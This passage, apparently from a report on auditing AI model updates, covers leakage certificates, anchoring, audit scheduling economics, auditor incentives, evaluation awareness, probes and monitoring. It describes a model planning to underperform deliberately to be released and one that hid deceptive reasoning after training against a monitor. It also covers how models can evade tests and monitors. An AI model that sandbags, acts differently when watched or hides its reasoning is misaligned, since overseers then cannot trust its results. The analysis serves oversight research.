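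*DiFR* also describes a test for auditors who have their own copy of the reference model and can see the probabilities it assigns to words. For each prompt, the auditor takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from the copy, then ranks the service's answer among the copy's by how likely the copy was to produce each one. If both are the same model, the ranks spread evenly over the whole range. An outsider can't do this for a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, but the similarity test needs only saved answers.

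An equality test suits a bank that has pinned a snapshot and wants to know whether the service still runs it. The test doesn't require anyone to decide which answers are right. A few hundred answers will rarely reveal a change that affects one prompt in 10,000, so a pass doesn't prove that nothing has changed. The test also can't help the bank decide whether to accept an update, because every useful update fails it.

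### Whether the new version is worse

Regression testing checks whether a new version is worse than the old one, which requires someone to know the right answers or judge which of two answers is better. No finite test can rule out every decline, so the auditor sets a margin in advance, such as one percentage point of accuracy, and checks whether the new version is worse by more than that. A stricter test also limits the number of right answers that become wrong, because customers who relied on those answers will notice the errors even if the average improves.

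Judging answers takes a lot of work, but the auditor can avoid most of it. When both versions give the same answer, it adds equally to both scores, so only disagreements can make one version score higher than the other. Usama and Qadir describe a recent method called DISCERN that has people label only the disagreements. In the bank's example, staff would judge the 100 complaints on which the versions disagree instead of all 1,000.

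A test of average accuracy would have passed the model trained on medical questions, because its score on other subjects went up. The test would have missed the problem Ferrario and Hatherley describe, in which users who have learned when to trust a system lose part of that knowledge.

### Whether it changed only where declared

Exemptions for changes planned in advance make sense only if somebody can show that an update stayed within its plan. Usama and Qadir say they know of no earlier way to show this for language models. They propose a "declared change envelope", a set of inputs for which the developer states, before training, that the update will change the model's behaviour.

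The developer can define the envelope by a rule, such as including every question that the bank's software labels as a mortgage question, or by a description that a fixed AI judge applies. Before training starts, the developer publishes a hash of the definition, which is a short code computed from its text. The hash doesn't reveal the definition, but if the developer later produces a different definition, the code won't match. Without the published hash, the developer could train the model, see which decisions had changed, and then define the envelope to include them.

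After training, the auditor gives both versions the same sample of customers' questions, while customers continue to receive only the old version's answers. Every changed decision outside the envelope counts as leakage. The auditor only has to compare two decisions, so nobody needs to know which is correct. If m is the share of traffic that falls inside the envelope, then

total change = m × in-scope change + (1 − m) × leakage.

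For the medical update, medical questions made up 18.4 per cent of the traffic. The update changed 22.1 per cent of the decisions inside the envelope and 9.9 per cent of those outside it. In total, it changed about 12.1 per cent of decisions (0.184 × 22.1 + 0.816 × 9.9). Only 4.1 points of that came from medical questions, so about two-thirds of the changes were outside the envelope, where the developer had declared none.

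The auditor has to limit leakage separately, because a limit on total change also counts the intended changes. In the medical update, the intended changes alone come to 4.1 per cent, so the update would fail a total limit of 4 per cent even with no leakage. The certificate must also state m, since a developer that declares all traffic to be in scope will have no leakage, however much the system's behaviour changes.

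### How far ordinary updates leak

Usama and Qadir tested whether real updates stay inside their envelopes, mainly using a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Both models are freely available and far less capable than GPT-6 Astra. The test set had about 34,000 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains. The updates included one on medical questions, one on legal questions, and a "policy" update that taught the rule for filing science news under business. Each update used about 2,000 examples and LoRA, a common method that needs little compute and trains a small set of extra weights while leaving the original ones unchanged.

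Only about 7 to 36 per cent of the decisions changed by these domain and policy updates were inside the declared area. Usama and Qadir also examined ten modified versions of the same models that other people had trained and published. These changed between 6 and 14 per cent of decisions, while overall accuracy moved by at most 1.7 points. One of them, a Russian-language adaptation, changed 14.1 per cent of decisions on English questions.

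Knowing the subject of an update helped little in predicting the leaks, which agrees with what Betley and colleagues found about flawed programming examples. An AI judge that read a description of the update did little better than chance at predicting which decisions outside the envelope would change. A short trial run of the training predicted them much better.

The best predictor of leakage was how far the update had shifted the model's probabilities on inputs outside the envelope. Usama and Qadir measure this shift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows the more they differ. They prove that a decision can change only if the divergence is at least g²/2, where g is the gap between the probabilities of the old model's two most probable options. Close decisions are therefore the most likely to change. If the old model gives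 60 per cent to A and 35 per cent to B, g is 0.25 and a divergence of about 0.03 may be enough. If it gives 95 per cent to A and 3 per cent to B, g is 0.92 and the divergence has to be at least 0.42.

This suggests a remedy, which Usama and Qadir call anchoring. During training, the developer also shows the model a sample of ordinary questions and penalises it for moving away from the old version's probabilities:

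training loss = loss on the new task + β × average divergence from the old version.

A larger β keeps the model closer to its old behaviour. Developers have long used similar penalties for other purposes. The table shows leakage with and without anchoring at β = 1.

| Update | Qwen, ordinary | Qwen, anchored | Llama, ordinary | Llama, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 9.9% | 3.3% | 15.9% | 5.2% |
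| Legal | 9.5% | 2.2% | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| Policy | 21.8% | 1.6% | 30.5% | 2.7% |

The auditor could certify that leakage was below 5 per cent for all six anchored LoRA updates but for none of the ordinary ones. Certifying the anchored updates required examining between 200 and 1,750 questions outside the envelope and, in some cases, raising β to 10. The certificates also held on nearly 12,000 questions that Usama and Qadir had not used to develop the method.

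Anchoring didn't always work. On a model from the French company Mistral, no update reached the 5 per cent level reliably, and on Qwen the anchored versions lost part of a small gain in medical accuracy. The developer could avoid leakage altogether by sending only the questions inside the envelope to the new model and the rest to the old one. In the experiments, this lost 10 to 25 per cent of the intended change because the judge that sorted the questions misclassified many inside the envelope as outside it.

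Reinforcement learning on maths problems, with a reward for each correct final answer, hardly needed the remedy. It leaked only about 1 to 2 per cent on multiple-choice questions in the two main models. Developers of the most capable models use a lot of this kind of training, so their updates may leak less than the table suggests. But Usama and Qadir did not test large updates that train a model for many tasks at once, which new releases usually involve.

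### How many cases the auditor needs

The arithmetic is simplest when no decision changes. Suppose the auditor wants to certify that leakage is below 5 per cent and accepts a 5 per cent risk of certifying an update that doesn't meet that limit. If leakage were exactly 5 per cent, the chance of seeing no changed decisions in n cases would be 0.95<sup>n</sup>, which first falls below 5 per cent at n = 59. The auditor can therefore choose 59 random cases outside the envelope, test them once, and issue the certificate if no decision has changed.

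The number of test cases is valid only if the auditor fixes it beforehand. An auditor who checks the results every few cases and stops as soon as they look good enough has many chances to pass an update by luck. In a simulation with a 2 per cent limit on leakage, Usama and Qadir recalculated an ordinary statistical bound after every five cases. They wrongly certified 33 per cent of updates whose leakage was exactly at the limit, when the intended risk was 5 per cent.

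Their rule for auditors who want to stop at any time compares two explanations of the results. One is that leakage equals the limit of 5 per cent. The other gives equal weight to every possible leakage rate from 0 to 100 per cent, which statisticians call a Beta(1,1) distribution. The auditor may issue the certificate once the changes seen so far are few enough and the second explanation fits the results at least twenty times better than the first. If no decision has changed after t cases, the second explanation gives that result a probability of 1/(t + 1), and the first gives it 0.95<sup>t</sup>. The auditor therefore needs

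1 / ((t + 1) × 0.95<sup>t</sup>) ≥ 20.

The left side is 19.9 at t = 157 and 20.8 at t = 158, so the auditor needs 158 cases. The rule requires the 99 extra cases because it lets the auditor stop at any time. Usama and Qadir also give a sharper rule for a limit that the auditor fixes in advance, which would reduce the number of cases to about 70.

These figures are all minimums. With a noise floor of 0.7 per cent, even an unchanged model would fail the fixed test about a third of the time, because at least one decision in the 59 cases would change. An update that changes 2.5 per cent of decisions, half the limit, would fail more than three-quarters of the time. An auditor who wants to allow one changed decision needs 93 cases, which is still a small sample. But the cases must be a random sample of real traffic, and the developer must not have used them in training.

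### What a certificate at 5 per cent permits

A leakage of 5 per cent would allow 500 changed answers in 10,000 outside the envelope, while the bank's limit for wrong answers about fees is 50. An update could be certified and still push the chatbot far over that limit. The auditor can't simply demand 0.5 per cent instead, because re-batching alone changes more decisions than that in most of the models tested.

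Small leakage therefore doesn't show that an update is safe. The certificate also doesn't cover changes inside the envelope. A developer could declare that an update changes answers about fees, make all of those answers worse, and have no leakage. Corrections outside the envelope also count as leakage, so an update that fixes old mistakes everywhere would fail. The bank needs the limit on wrong answers as well as the limit on leakage.

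An average can also hide a group of questions on which nearly all the answers have changed. In one experiment, Usama and Qadir used anchoring while teaching Qwen false facts. Overall leakage was only 5.3 per cent, but the update changed about 90 per cent of the answers to one group of related questions that it was not supposed to affect. An auditor who cares about a particular group, such as customers reporting fraud, has to test it separately.

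Leakage accumulates over a series of updates. If the first and last versions answer a question differently, at least one update in between must have changed the answer, so the total drift outside all the envelopes can't exceed the sum of the leakage from each update. At 5 per cent per update, this limit reaches 100 per cent after twenty updates and no longer guarantees anything. Usama and Qadir applied four successive updates and found that decisions outside the envelopes drifted by 19 per cent on Qwen and 41 per cent on Llama without anchoring, and by about 4 and 6 per cent with it. When they compared the last anchored version directly with the original, they could certify limits of 5.2 and 6.8 per cent. Adding up the certificates for the separate updates gave looser limits of 12.0 and 17.6 per cent, which is another reason to compare each new version with the certified one.

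The preprint dates from November 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it. Usama and Qadir have published their code, which should make checking easier.

### Open-ended conversation

All these certificates concern decisions that a program can compare exactly, such as the choice of an option, but chatbots mostly produce longer texts. Usama and Qadir gave the models 2,000 opening messages from conversations and had a larger language model judge whether two replies had the same substance. When they ran the same model with its inputs batched differently, 21 per cent of Qwen's replies and 11 per cent of Llama's changed in substance. A model generates each word based on the words before it, so a rounding difference that changes one early word can change everything after it. Usama and Qadir did not check the judge's error rate against human readers, so some of the apparent changes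 may be the judge's mistakes.

With that much noise, neither the unchanged model nor any update could be certified at 5 or even 10 per cent. The comparison still gave some information, since ordinary updates changed the substance of 40 to 51 per cent of replies, while most anchored updates changed 23 to 36 per cent.

Server software that gives the same result however it groups requests would remove much of the noise. Until providers use it, the auditor can record only the decision in each reply. Usama and Qadir recorded only whether the model refused each of 720 unsafe requests, and the noise floor fell to between 0.3 and 1.0 per cent. The medical update changed 1.4 to 2.1 per cent of these decisions. The bank could likewise record only the fee that its chatbot quotes. Flattery would be harder to record this way, because somebody would first have to decide how much praise is too much.

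## How developers and models may respond to repeated audits

Models sometimes recognise a test and may not behave during it as they do in use, but comparing two versions is useful only if both do. Developers can also adapt to audits and may let their safety work lapse between them, in which case repeating the audit is not useful.

### When cutting safety work pays

Imagine that a developer can skip part of its safety work in any month, for instance by releasing an update without first having experts attack it. It gains g, the wages, computing power and time it saves, which is one reason to ask developers what they spend on safety. An auditor catches it with probability p, and it then pays a penalty F, which includes any fine as well as the loss of its certificate and some of its customers. Skipping the work costs pF on average, so it pays when

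g > pF.

If an auditor can afford four audits in twelve months and picks the months at random and in secret, each month has a one-in-three chance of an audit. To deter the developer from skipping the work, the penalty has to be more than three times what it saves by skipping a month. If it saves $1 million a month, the penalty has to exceed $3 million.

If the auditor publishes the four dates instead, p is 1 in the four audit months, and any penalty above $1 million is enough to deter the developer. In the other eight months p is zero, so no penalty deters the developer, and it could save $8 million a year while passing every audit.

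This example assumes that the developer knows all three quantities, cares only about the average result, and can stop and restart its safety work from month to month. It also assumes that an audit always reveals skipped work, but only in the month of the audit. If an audit finds skipped work only half the time, p falls to one in six and the penalty has to exceed 6g. A published calendar works much better if the auditor can read logs of earlier months. With an audit at the end of every third month, a developer that never does the work gains 3g before each audit and then certainly pays F. A penalty above 3g deters it, just as with the secret draw, provided that the developer can't alter the logs.

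A developer can also use past audits to predict later ones. After the fourth, it knows that no more will come that year, which leaves an average of 1.6 months without deterrence. The auditor can prevent this by deciding afresh each month, with a one-in-three chance of an audit. This still averages four audits a year, but the number varies from year to year.

Secrecy isn't always better, though. If the law caps the penalty at 2g, four secret audits deter nothing, because the average penalty for skipping the work is only two-thirds of g. Publishing the four audit dates would deter skipping in those months. The auditor could do better by naming seven months and secretly choosing four of them for audits, which raises the average penalty to slightly more than g in all seven. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) reports that the economist Edward Lazear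 similarly concluded in 2006 that monitoring should be predictable when it is very costly and random otherwise.

### Fixed and random inspections

In Varas and colleagues' model, there are no fines, and firms make an effort only to protect their reputation. A firm's product is of either high or low quality. Customers can't see which, so they pay according to how likely they think high quality is. Effort makes high quality more likely, and high quality lasts for a while once achieved. A regulator can pay for an inspection, which reveals the quality to everyone. The regulator wants the firm to make a full effort at all times, while spending as little as possible on inspections itself.

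When inspection dates are fixed, the firm has the least reason to try just after an inspection, because quality may change again before the next one. The regulator must therefore inspect often enough to motivate the firm even then, which gives the firm more incentive than it needs the rest of the time. Random inspections avoid this excess if the chance of an inspection is the same at every moment.

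Full effort is worthwhile for the firm as long as

average of e<sup>−(r + λ)T</sup> ≥ k(r + λ)/λ,

where T is the time until the next inspection, r is the rate at which the firm discounts future income, λ is the rate at which quality can change, and k is the cost of effort as a share of what a perfect reputation earns. If r is 0.1 a year, λ is 0.9 and k is 0.45, the right-hand side is 0.5. With fixed dates, the left-hand side just after an inspection is e<sup>−T</sup>, which falls to 0.5 when T is 0.69 years. The regulator has to inspect about every eight months, or 1.44 times a year. If it inspects at random m times a year on average, the left-hand side is m/(m + 1), so one inspection a year is enough. In this example, randomness saves about 30 per cent of the inspections.

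Inspections can also be valuable for what the regulator learns from them. A school inspectorate, for instance, can use what it learns to help parents find better schools. The regulator learns very little by inspecting again straight away, so it does better to wait until its knowledge is out of date. Varas and colleagues find that fixed dates are best when the regulator mainly wants information and firms need little encouragement to maintain quality, and that random inspections are best when effort is expensive for the firm. A regulator that wants both to gather information and to encourage quality may do best with a mixture. It leaves each firm alone for a set time after an inspection, then inspects some firms as soon as that time is up and puts the rest in a pool from which it draws at random.

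An AI auditor has reason to use both kinds of timing. It knows least about a system just after a new model comes out, so there is good reason to audit at every major release. Unannounced checks are better suited to duties that continue between releases, such as keeping a filter switched on or recording changes. The economic model doesn't quite fit, because quality in it changes at unpredictable moments, whereas a developer chooses when to replace an AI model.

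Some evidence from outside AI suggests that random inspections work. Varas and colleagues cite a study of American workplaces in which injury rates fell 9.4 per cent at companies that the federal safety agency inspected at random, compared with companies it didn't inspect. The study compared random inspections with none, so it doesn't show whether random inspections work better than fixed ones.

The value of surprise audits also depends on whether firms can report their own failures. In *Relational enforcement*, Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) study a firm that can tell the inspector when it is not complying. In their model, the inspector gets the most compliance by inspecting at fixed intervals and suspending inspections while the firm reports that it is not complying. Surprise may therefore matter less in an AI regime that makes it worthwhile for developers to report their own lapses.

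### How long a certificate should last

In the previous model, the regulator chooses when to inspect. *Dynamic Certification and Reputation for Quality* (Marinovic, Skrzypacz and Varas, 2018) instead considers firms that choose when to pay for a certificate, as an AI developer might under a voluntary scheme.

The firm again has the weakest incentive just after certification. An improvement is worth less to the firm the longer it has to wait for the next certificate, because quality may change in the meantime. If the wait is t years, the improvement is worth e<sup>−(r + λ)t</sup> of what it would be worth at the time of certification. With the same r and λ as before, that is 61 per cent for six months and 14 per cent for two years. A certificate that lasts too long therefore gives the firm little reason to keep working on quality.

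Certificates that expire too soon can also remove a firm's reason to invest in quality. If customers expect a new certificate every few months, a firm that doesn't get one appears to have something to hide, so firms have to keep paying. The fees can use up everything a firm earns from a good reputation. Marinovic and colleagues call this an over-certification trap. In their basic model, cheaper certificates don't solve the problem, because customers then expect them more often.

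An industry standard can help by setting how long a certificate lasts, so that customers don't become suspicious when a firm has no newer one. Choosing the period is still difficult. In 1990, American medical boards began requiring specialists to renew their certificates every ten years. When the boards' umbrella organisation moved to intervals of two to five years in 2014, more than 20,000 doctors signed a petition to go back to ten.

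The model's most extreme result is that firms invest in quality only after their reputation has collapsed. This result assumes that quality never falls while a firm invests fully, but Marinovic and colleagues expect the trap itself to exist under more general conditions. AI developers might fall into the trap if one company advertised a new certificate with every small update and its competitors felt they had to do the same. An agreed rule on which updates need a new certificate would reduce that pressure.

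### Five audit policies in a simulation

These economic models assume that an inspection reveals the truth. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, by Florian Burnat and Brittany Davidson, examines what an auditor can miss when it relies on a company's own reports.

In their simulation, a company reports one figure in each of twelve rounds, which represent six years of half-yearly reports. The figure could be the share of complaints that a chatbot handles correctly. When the auditor audits a round, it learns the true figure and objects if the report differs from it by more than

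1.96 × √(m(1 − m)/n),

where m is the reported figure and n is the number of cases behind it. This margin allows for chance. For a reported figure of 50 per cent, it is 3.1 percentage points if the report covers 1,000 cases and 9.8 points if it covers only 100.

Burnat and Davidson compared five audit policies, and the table shows how each performed against reports that overstated the figure by five points. They ran every combination thirty times.

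| Audit policy | Rounds before the auditor detects a constant overstatement | False reports in rounds without an audit | Detects an overstatement based on 100 cases | Detects misreporting timed around known audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | 5 | 11 | No | No |
| Every third round | 2 | 8 | No | No |
| Four random rounds, published in advance | 1.3 on average | 8 | No | No |
| Every third round, with at least 500 cases | 2 | 8 | Yes | No |
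| Two audits, and every round after a suspicious gap | 4 | 4 | No | No |

More frequent audits find a constant overstatement sooner, but they don't help if the reports rest on too few cases. Even an auditor who checked all twelve rounds would accept a five-point overstatement each time if the margin was 9.8 points. A minimum sample size solves this, because the auditor can reject a report for insufficient evidence without proving it false. The drawback is that the minimum also rejects honest reports that cover few cases. A bank may have only 200 customers who reported fraud last year, and a minimum of 500 would reject any report about them.

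Adding audits after a suspicious gap halves the number of false reports that escape an audit, but the policy has no effect if the auditor never sees such a gap. When the company reported honestly in the two rounds it knew the auditor would check, the auditor saw no gap and added no audits. When the reports covered only 100 cases, the auditor did become suspicious and audited more rounds, but still couldn't object formally because the gap was within the margin.

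Choosing the audit rounds at random made no difference to a company that knew which rounds they were. Burnat and Davidson therefore ran the random policy again and kept the draw private. They tested one company that overstated its figure in every round and another that guessed the audit dates and reported honestly on those. The auditor detected both in all thirty runs, after an average of 1.3 and 2.1 rounds. The guessing company was likely to be caught, since it had only a 1 in 495 chance of correctly picking all four audit rounds out of twelve. But a company that misreported in just one round would escape detection two times out of three, so the size of the penalty still matters when the dates are secret.

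An auditor also has to avoid accusing honest companies. With this margin, an honest company whose figures vary by chance fails about one audit in twenty, so it has an almost one in five chance of failing at least one of four audits. Burnat and Davidson tried a wider margin that accounts for the number of audits. It kept the overall risk of a false accusation to 6.5 per cent or less, but the auditor then needed 4.2 rounds instead of 2.7 to detect a company that picked the most favourable of several estimates.

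These results come from a simulation in which the auditor knows the true figure exactly and the system never receives an update. Burnat and Davidson chose some of the numbers so that each weakness would appear. The simulated companies gain nothing from misreporting and lose nothing when the auditor detects it, so the results can't show whether a real developer would find misreporting worthwhile or how many do it. They do show that a secret schedule and a minimum sample size address separate problems, and an auditor probably needs both.

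### Paying auditors by results

A penalty deters developers only if auditors check them properly, and auditors respond to incentives too. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) argue in *Both Eyes Open* that paying auditors for each unsafe developer they catch could leave a country with no good auditors.

Bova and colleagues model a "regulatory market", in which the government sets safety targets and every AI company must hire a licensed private regulator, which acts as an auditor. An auditor can invest in good tools and staff or save the money. Companies see which it has done and then decide whether to develop their systems safely. Bova and colleagues focus mainly on cases where society would prefer companies to be careful but the companies gain more by rushing.

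Suppose good tools cost an auditor 1 unit and let it catch an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, while an auditor without them catches nobody. The government pays a bounty of 1.2 units for each unsafe company caught. If the auditor buys the tools, the companies see this and behave safely, so it earns no bounties and loses 1 unit. If it doesn't, the companies take risks, but it can't catch them and breaks even. Auditors therefore learn not to buy the tools, and the companies remain unsafe. A larger bounty doesn't help, because an auditor with good tools still has nobody to catch.

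Bova and colleagues suggest paying every auditor the 1.2 units and taking the money back from any that missed an unsafe company. An auditor that invests in the tools keeps the payment and gains 0.2 units. One that doesn't invest loses the payment when the government discovers what it missed. The payment only has to be slightly more than the cost of the tools, but the government pays it for deterrence even in years when there is nothing to find.

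In a simulation, fifty auditors and fifty companies gradually copied whoever was doing best. Auditors didn't invest under the bounty, but many did under the alternative. After companies had been safe for a long time, some auditors stopped investing and unsafe behaviour could return. The alternative also led to some unnecessary caution where the risks were low, which a more generous payment would increase.

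The argument against bounties depends on companies knowing how good their auditor is before they decide how to behave. If they had to guess, some would probably guess wrong, and a good auditor would then earn bounties. Developers who work closely with an auditor for months are likely to have a fair idea of its abilities, so the assumption is reasonable for the deeper kinds of audit. The alternative is also demanding, because it requires the government to find out about failures that the auditor missed.

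### How evaluation awareness can distort a comparison

An honest developer can still get a misleading result if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) reproduces an early example from Anthropic's Claude 3.7. The model had read that a high score in biology would prevent its release. It planned to get some answers wrong, but then reasoned that this might be a test of ethical behaviour and gave the correct ones. The auditor would see a good result without learning what the model would have done if it hadn't suspected a test.

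A model can behave differently when tested without being conscious or wanting anything. Kovařík and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen cars that detected emissions tests and temporarily switched to a cleaner mode. People wrote the Volkswagen software to do this, but such behaviour can also arise without anyone intending it. In one computer simulation of evolution, researchers wanted to keep out fast-replicating organisms, so they measured replication rates at particular times. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly during the measurements and quickly the rest of the time.

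Repeated audits could have a similar effect on AI models. If a developer keeps retraining a model until it passes the same tests, the scores alone won't show whether it behaves well in general or only in situations that resemble the tests.

Evaluation awareness is a particular problem for comparisons between versions, because a newer model may be better at recognising tests. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10 per cent of tasks that it takes to be real and in 1 per cent of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises a share a of the tests, the auditor will measure a violation rate of

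(1 − a) × 10% + a × 1%.

An old version that recognises 20 per cent of the tests as tests breaks the rule in 8.2 per cent of all tests. A new version that recognises 70 per cent breaks it in 3.7 per cent. The measured rate has fallen by more than half, though both versions break the rule equally often in real use. Even if the new version were worse, breaking the rule in 15 per cent of real tasks, its measured rate would be only 5.2 per cent. Giving both versions the same prompts doesn't remove this error, because they interpret the prompts differently.

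These percentages are invented, but AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that the concern applies to current models. Compared with its predecessors, the model's outputs more often included remarks that its surroundings might be simulated, but it also attacked other people's software more often. Recognising a test therefore doesn't always make a model look safer, since a model may take risks in an apparent simulation that it would avoid in real use. Auditors can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that every result overstates the model's safety.

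The auditor can at least report results separately for runs in which the model mentions that it may be in a test and runs in which it doesn't. If the model breaks the rule about equally often in both groups, awareness is less likely to explain the overall result. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, the auditor's software may miss some of the remarks, as AISI's did, and the two groups may contain different kinds of task.

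### How much a clean test record proves

Kovařík and colleagues use a simple calculation to show how much it matters whether a model can recognise tests. In their example, a company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its code-writing AI system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developer didn't intend. A misaligned system would sometimes put security flaws into the code on purpose. The company gives the system 1,000 tests and plans to use it 10,000 times.

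If a misaligned system inserts a flaw in 1 per cent of tasks, whether or not they are tests, its chance of passing all 1,000 tests is 0.99<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 0.004 per cent. If the initial probability that the system is misaligned was 50 per cent, it falls to less than 1 in 20,000 after 1,000 clean results.

If a misaligned system always recognises tests and behaves well in them, it is as certain to pass as an aligned one. Passing therefore leaves the probability that the system is misaligned at 50 per cent, and another million tests of the same kind wouldn't change it.

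Between these extremes, only the tests that the system mistakes for real use provide evidence. If it recognises 90 per cent of the tests as tests, 100 useful ones remain, and a clean record reduces the probability of misalignment to about 27 per cent. If it recognises 99 per cent, only ten remain, and a clean record reduces the probability only to about 47 per cent. The company could learn more from a few realistic tests than from thousands of obvious ones.

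Realistic tests can also miss rare failures. A system that inserted a flaw in one task out of 1,000 would have about a 37 per cent chance of passing every one of 1,000 tests, even if it couldn't recognise any of them. It would insert about ten flaws in 10,000 uses. The company needs enough tests to rule out the failure rate it is concerned about, and a reason to believe that the system can't tell the tests from real work.

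### Claims that behavioural tests cannot verify

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) turns this problem into a general argument about regulation. Seth and Sankarapu observe that laws and guidelines increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives or won't escape human control. Developers mostly provide evidence from behavioural tests, which record how a model responds to its inputs. But a model that hides an objective during a test leaves the same record as a model without one, so an auditor can't use the record to tell them apart.

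The argument doesn't apply to every safety claim. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for measuring bias or for showing that a model has a certain ability. For example, a model that writes a working cyberattack in a test can write cyberattacks. The main difficulty is showing that something is absent. If the model fails to write a cyberattack, the auditor learns less, because the model may lack the ability or may not have used it.

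A safety claim is called "fragile" if an independent party can't check it reproducibly, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support it. A fragile claim may still be true. For example, a developer that says its model has no hidden objectives, and offers only a long list of passed tests as evidence, may well be right, but the list justifies less confidence than its length suggests.

This standard is arguably too strict, since no finite amount of evidence proves that something is absent, and regulators in other fields act on probabilities. The calculation by Kovařík and colleagues shows that behavioural tests can greatly reduce the probability of a hidden problem, provided the model can't recognise the tests. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether anyone can establish that it can't. An auditor can test a chatbot that answers questions about bank fees with real customers' questions,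 which look the same in a test as in use. But the auditor can't use a company's real network to test an agent that might do serious damage if it controlled that network. A capable model may notice that the substitute is artificial, so behavioural evidence is weakest for some of the most serious risks.

### Evidence from inside the model

An auditor who can't rely on behaviour alone can also examine the model's internal workings. As a model processes text, it produces many intermediate numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple program that learns to recognise a pattern in them, for example by comparing activations from honest answers with those from deliberately deceptive ones. Seth and Sankarapu report an experiment in which such probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones.

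A probe that catches 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags about 1% of honest ones would still produce many false alarms if deception were rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is deceptive. Among 100,000 answers, the probe would correctly flag between 95 and 99 and wrongly flag about 1,000, so only about one flag in eleven would be correct. An auditor could use the flags to decide which answers to read closely, but not as proof that the model had lied.

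Internal evidence can also show what a model's answers don't. Seth and Sankarapu cite work on reasoning models in which probes detected an intention to refuse a harmful request. That intention dropped sharply partway through the reasoning. Someone who read only the answer would see that the model complied, but not that it had come close to refusing.

In one contest, teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. The teams with tools for examining the model's internals did much better than a team that had neither the tools nor access to the data. This supports the use of such tools, but the contest doesn't show how much they contributed by themselves, because that team lacked both.

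Seth and Sankarapu suggest comparing a model's internals before and after training, which is particularly useful for a cross-version audit. If a pattern associated with deception becomes stronger after an update, the auditor has a reason to investigate even when the test scores haven't changed. They also propose activation patching, in which a researcher replaces some of the model's activations and checks how the answer changes. This helps show whether a pattern influences the model's behaviour or merely accompanies it.

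They don't claim that internal examination can replace behavioural tests. Models often use the same internal components to represent several things, which makes those components hard to interpret, and some elaborate methods have done worse than simple probes on practical tasks. A probe trained on one version may also stop working on the next, because retraining changes the activations. The auditor would need to check it again on known examples of honesty and deception, and a probe that detects deception staged for an experiment may still miss other kinds.

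A developer can also make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence by training against what it reveals. Kovařík and colleagues recount how OpenAI penalised one of its reasoning models whenever the model's written reasoning revealed deception. The model learned to hide the signs but kept much of the behaviour. An auditor should therefore ask both what a monitor found and whether the developer has used any monitor's results in training.

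### Monitoring in use

Monitoring a model in use avoids part of the problem, because the auditor doesn't have to predict real behaviour from a test. In the coding example, a misaligned system that passed every test would still insert flaws in 1 per cent of its real tasks, or about 100 in 10,000. If reviewers examined 500 of the 10,000 at random and recognised every flaw, they would have less than a 1 per cent chance of finding none.

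A model may recognise that someone is monitoring it, just as it may recognise a test. This matters less if the monitoring is permanent, because a model that behaves well whenever it is monitored will then behave well throughout its use. It is a problem if reviewers look only at certain times or customers and the model can tell which. Reviewers can choose tasks at random, and give the model no sign of which ones they chose, for the same reason that auditors keep audit dates secret.

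But reviewers may take a deliberate security flaw for an ordinary mistake or miss it altogether. If they recognised only one flaw in ten, the chance of finding none in 500 tasks would rise from less than 1 per cent to about 61 per cent. Monitoring also finds a problem only after the model has begun to cause it. That may be acceptable for a wrong answer about bank fees, which the bank can correct, but not for an action that does irreversible harm the first time. The developer has to test for those risks before release, even though evaluation awareness weakens the evidence from such tests the most.

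## What disclosing safety resources would add

Tests before release give the weakest evidence about some of the most serious risks, so it matters how hard a developer has looked for those risks. If the developer disclosed the money, staff, computing power and testing time it used for safety, a bank could see whether the developer put as much effort into the October version of its model as into the March version, which test scores don't show.

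### Four measures of effort

Spending measures the widest range of safety work, because wages, computing power and outside contractors all have a price. But a fall in spending doesn't always mean that a developer has done less. If the price of computing power halves, the developer can run the same tests for less money.

Staff numbers avoid this problem, but forty researchers without enough computing power (compute) may achieve less than ten who have it. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) proposes that developers disclose every quarter what they spend on compute for each stage of training, for safety work, and for inference (running the finished model for users). A developer could also report safety compute as a share of the total, but that share can fall even as safety compute grows. For example, if a developer doubles its total compute and increases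 safety compute by 50%, the share falls by a quarter.

Testing time per release is the closest of the four to a certificate, because it concerns one version of one system. It can mean staff-weeks, or the number of days testers have with the final version before launch. Extra staff can't fully make up for a short testing period, because testers often need the result of one attack before they can design the next.

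### Effort between tests

Suppose a developer employs forty people to evaluate its models. Ignoring holidays, they supply 2,080 staff-weeks a year, or 520 for each of four annual releases. If the developer moves to ten releases a year with the same staff and safety budget, each release gets 208 staff-weeks, which is 60 per cent less. The developer would need a hundred evaluators to keep giving each release 520.

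The test results may even look better afterwards. Automatic tests take the same few hours as before, so the lost time comes out of open-ended work, such as inventing new attacks and reading transcripts. Suppose the evaluators found 52 faults in the March version in 520 staff-weeks and 26 in the October version in 208. The number of faults found halved, but the rate rose from 10 to 12.5 per 100 staff-weeks. Testers find the easiest faults first, so a shorter search has a higher rate, and the rise doesn't prove that the October version is worse. But the bank no longer has a good reason to think that it is better.

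The main argument for disclosing safety resources is that a series of figures shows whether the developer is keeping up the work behind a test result, while the test shows only how the system behaved at one moment. A cut in that work might appear in the figures months before it leads to an incident. Disclosure would also make it harder for a developer to neglect safety work between audits, when a penalty may not deter it, because its report would show that it had spent less on wages and compute.

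Ten small updates may need less testing than four large ones, so the developer would have to report staff-weeks for each release along with a description of what changed. More effort also doesn't help if it goes into the wrong tests. OpenAI had no release test for flattery when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, and a team twice the size using the same tests would probably have approved it too.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

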